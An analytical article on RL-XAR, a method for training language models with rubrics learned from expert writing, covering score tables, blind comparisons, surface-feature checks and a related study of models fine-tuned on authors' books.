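The first trial used 32 sections from eight papers to guide the revisions and 20 sections from five other papers to check them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rival sections, generated the rubrics and judged the results. Over seven rounds of revision, the gap on the five other papers rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76, turning positive in the fourth round.

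Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The experts' average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0, which was still just half of the available marks.

The reversal also occurred when GPT-5.6 replaced Muse Spark as the judge. With the same kind of learned rubrics, the experts led by 1.65. The result did vary with the model that revised the instructions. Over three runs each, Kimi K2.6 and Opus 5 found rubrics that favoured the experts, while Muse Spark struggled to.

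### What the rubrics came to reward

The revised instructions put 35% to 40% of the weight on whether a section keeps to its purpose. An introduction, for example, should identify a gap in knowledge and sketch the contribution, without describing the model's architecture or listing exact results. A single minor detail that belongs elsewhere limits the score on this criterion to 5. Other criteria reward selecting the right material, being concise, and including only the specific details the section needs.

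This is sensible advice for a writer who includes too much, but parts of it are too strict as a general standard. Under the instructions, any mention of a paper's own method in its related-work section is an immediate critical failure. The related-work section of *Aligning Autoresearch* would fail because it names RL-XAR and explains how it differs from earlier methods, which readers usually want to know. The rule makes more sense as a correction for models that fill the related-work section with a summary of the paper itself.

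The rubrics therefore depend on the model whose writing is compared with the expert's, as well as on the expert. If that model had left out too much, the same procedure might have produced rubrics that reward including more.

### Scores for papers, stories and Wikipedia sections

The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. For each task it wrote 16 answers, and a much larger Qwen model scored them. GPT-5.6 judged the final tests, so the model could not do well merely by exploiting its training judge's quirks. The table sets the score of the human passages at 10:

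| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For stories, the model read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners wrote the novels used to develop and test the rubrics. The researchers favoured these authors' less popular books and dropped passages that a model could recite. All the books were out of copyright, so the standard was largely the prose of about a century ago. That suits a task that requires matching an existing style, but it is a strange standard for a chatbot's everyday answers.

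The Wikipedia task used articles that had passed the site's quality review. The researchers suggest that the training judge was too weak to recognise the difference between expert and model writing in these articles. They have some evidence that the choice of judge matters. When the untrained Qwen3.5-27B applied the learned rubrics, it ranked Muse Spark's writing above the human passages for both stories and Wikipedia, while stronger judges ranked the human passages higher. But the training judge, a larger Qwen model, also ranked the human Wikipedia passages higher, by about 1.1 points.

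Another plausible explanation is that the model lacked knowledge. It had to write about fairly obscure subjects without sources, and learning to choose and arrange facts doesn't help much if the model doesn't know them. Giving every writer the same sources would show how much of the remaining difference is due to writing.

### A score that fell after training

The paper task went through two rounds of training. Before each round, the researchers learned new rubrics aimed at the current model's faults, and after the second they learned a third set for testing only. The final score of 9.6 is the lowest of the model's scores on the three sets. The separate scores show more about what the training did:

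| Rubrics | Untrained | After first training | After second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Second set | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, never used in training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The first round of training raised the score only on the rubrics it used. The score on the third set stayed the same, and the score on the second set fell by 3.4 points. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the researchers designed the second set to find faults in the model after this round. But the untrained model did well on the same rubrics, so those faults must have appeared or grown during training. A developer who stopped after this round and looked only at the first set would have believed that the model wrote better than the experts.

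The second round restored the score on the second set to its original level, but no higher. It also produced the only gain on the third set, from 8.4 to 9.6, which is the best evidence in these scores of a general improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 9.6 on the third set, so the trained model's lead in the overall ranking comes from rubrics it had trained on. However, the third set was designed to expose the trained model's particular weaknesses, which puts it at somewhat of a disadvantage in this comparison.

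The second set of rubrics had been revised to rank experts ahead of one trained model, but it ranked the same experts behind many others. Most of the models in the comparison scored above 10 on it, including the untrained Qwen3.5-27B. This is a reason to keep using the earlier rubrics, as the researchers did in the second round of training.

Stories and Wikipedia sections had only one round of training. The story score of 8.2 was measured with the same learned rubrics used in training, but with a different judge. If story training was like the first round of paper training, the gain might be much smaller on a fresh set of rubrics. The researchers also tried training the writer and the rubric generator together, which raised the story score from 2.8 to 6.0 on the earlier, fixed rubrics. This may be fairer evidence, because the model was not trained directly on those rubrics.

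### Thirty-eight blind comparisons

The researchers themselves also compared passages from the trained and untrained models, without knowing which model had written which. For sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model 16 times and the untrained model twice. For stories, the result was 19 to 1 in favor of the trained model. Chance alone would very rarely produce results this lopsided.

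But the readers had designed the method and knew what its rubrics rewarded. They reported that the untrained model often wrote a short version of the whole paper, a fault the rubrics penalise. In the stories, they disliked how poorly it matched the original style and its use of similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". These complaints are reasonable, but outside readers might have noticed other faults, including new ones in the trained model. The researchers call both comparisons small and preliminary.

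The baseline was also weak. Beating an untrained Qwen model shows improvement, but not that the writing approaches an expert's or that learned rubrics work better than ordinary ones. A model trained for just as long on ordinary rubrics would have been a more informative baseline.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, was much less cautious when he announced the work on social media in September, claiming to have "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for this claim consisted of 38 judgments, and that nobody outside Meta had yet tested the method.

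### Quality or signs of human authorship

RL-XAR assumes that the expert's passage is better than the model's. If it is, rubrics that favour the expert may partly measure quality. But expert and model passages also differ in ways that have little to do with quality, and these differences can also widen the gap between their scores.

When both passages have an acceptable length, the gap on one rubric is

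$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(s_i(\text{expert}) - s_i(\text{model})\bigr)$$

Since the weights add up to 1, the gap is a weighted average of the differences on each criterion. Suppose the expert's passage scores 1 point higher on choice of material and 4 points higher on variation in sentence length. With equal weights, the gap is 2.5. Giving sentence length nine-tenths of the weight raises it to 3.7. The procedure therefore favours the criterion on which the two passages differ most, even if it matters little to a reader.

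The researchers compare their method with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The comparison points to a risk that the method could reward text for resembling expert writing rather than for being good. The limits on Kimi K2.6 reduce this risk. It had no access to the passages, so it had little chance to base criteria on incidental differences, such as experts using more semicolons, and most of the criteria it wrote do concern writing.

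The researchers also checked whether the gap depended on how well the human papers were written. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. These leads should be about the same if the rubrics detect only human authorship. The differences suggest that the rubrics respond to something that varies among human authors.

This is useful evidence, but the ratings of the papers apparently came from Muse Spark 1.1, the model the researchers used to measure writing quality. The 13 papers used to develop and test the rubrics were also the ones it rated highest out of 400. The check therefore shows that the learned rubrics partly agree with a model's ratings of human papers. Ratings by researchers in each paper's field would make it much more convincing. Even the poor papers beat GPT-5.6, which is also a little suspicious. GPT-5.6 may write worse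 sections than weak authors do, or the rubrics may give some credit for human writing habits regardless of their quality.

The surface features of the stories point in another direction:

| Story continuations | Human | Untrained | RL-XAR | RL-XAR with surface reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
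| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The untrained model's sentences were shorter than the human ones, but after training they were almost 60% longer than the human ones. On an overall measure of 12 such features, the trained stories resembled the human ones less than the untrained stories did. The story rubrics therefore can't have rewarded human habits of this kind, and they didn't discourage overlong sentences that any reader could notice.

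For the last column, a program multiplied the rubric score by a second score for surface resemblance to the expert's passage. Each of 12 features earned full credit if it was within one standard deviation of its value in that passage, and less credit the further it was outside that range. Including the second score corrected most of the change in sentence length without lowering the rubric score. It hardly affected question and exclamation marks, which stayed far below the human rate, perhaps because a feature can differ quite a lot from the expert's value before it loses any credit.

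The surface reward measures resemblance to expert writing, and a program can calculate it exactly, so the model cannot raise its score by persuading a judge. But the reward covers only features that someone has thought to count. The 12 features include commas and word lengths but no list of overused words, so the results don't show whether the model started overusing a new phrase.

### Models fine-tuned on authors' books

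A developer can also train on expert writing without turning it into rubrics. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested this with 28 trained writers, 27 of them current or former students in graduate creative writing programmes. The writers and the models imitated acclaimed authors such as Ottessa Moshfegh and Marilynne Robinson in passages of 200 to 450 words.

For each of 50 authors, the human writers and the models received the same 20 sample excerpts, description of the author's style and summary of what the new passage should contain. Three writers wrote passages for each author. They were paid $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author.

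For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn each description into the author's original words. The generated text appeared only in the prompt, so all the prose the model learned to write came from people. The researchers left out of the training data the passage that the writers and the model would later imitate.

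Three of the expert writers and five general readers judged each pair of human and machine passages without being told who had written them. The experts never judged their own work. The table shows how often a majority chose the machine's passage:

| Readers and question | Prompted models | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts: closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
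| General readers: writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| General readers: closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

When GPT-4o was prompted without fine-tuning, the experts preferred its passage on quality in 12% of comparisons. Fine-tuning raised that share about fivefold. The two conditions used somewhat different sets of authors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

The experts' final preference for the machine was modest, at about 56 of 90 pairs. The share was 58% in the larger dataset that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon analysed. The two papers come from the same research programme, so their results are not independent. The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help.

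The task may have favoured the model, which had trained on an author's complete works, an average of 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice, which is not necessarily what they do best. The researchers did not compare the model's passages with the original authors' own, because readers might have recognised those or found them online. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can beat trained writers at a short imitation, but not that it can write as well as the authors it imitated. It also doesn't show whether the model can handle plot or structure over a whole book.

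### Expert text and expert judgment

The experts' change of mind suggests that they had not rejected prompted text just because a machine wrote it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon think that fine-tuning may have removed the clichés and ornamental language that had put them off. Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between experts and other readers on writing quality from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, so a developer may not always have to choose which group to please.

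It also shows that RL-XAR's central assumption, that the expert's text is better than the model's, becomes less reliable as the model improves. Applied to this fine-tuned model, the method would label the human passage as better in every pair, although expert readers preferred the machine's in most of them. The rubrics would then be fitted to mostly wrong labels, and signs of human authorship would be among the few features that still reliably predicted them.

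A developer could use experts' verdicts instead, since a verdict can be favorable or unfavorable. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the researchers prompt a model to write a rubric from an expert grader's critiques and scores of short stories, so that a cheaper grader can imitate the expert. They want the two graders to agree on each story's advantage, or how it compares with the others, because reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the absolute score. When the expert is a person, though, verdicts on new stories take more of that person's time, whereas RL-XAR uses expert texts that already exist.

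Expert verdicts have weaknesses too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts wrote longer explanations than the general readers and paid more attention to narrative voice and imagery. But in a later interview, one admitted looking mainly for "just readability" and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more original one. Several of the 21 writers interviewed said that learning who had written the passages had shaken their confidence in their own judgment, so their verdicts might be different now, even on the same text.

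The passages from this study could help test learned rubrics. A rubric that measures quality should usually agree with the experts, including on pairs where they preferred the machine-written passage, while one that detects human authorship would favour the human passage almost every time. RL-XAR's story rubrics would need some adapting, since they score continuations, but the test would require no new human judgments.

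It would also be worth fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B directly on the roughly 2,240 expert paper sections that Meta collected for training. RL-XAR learned its rubrics from a few dozen other sections and used the large collection mainly for writing tasks and target lengths. Outside experts could then compare the fine-tuned model with the model trained on rubrics. If direct imitation worked as well, a developer could use the expert writing without relying on a judge to interpret it.
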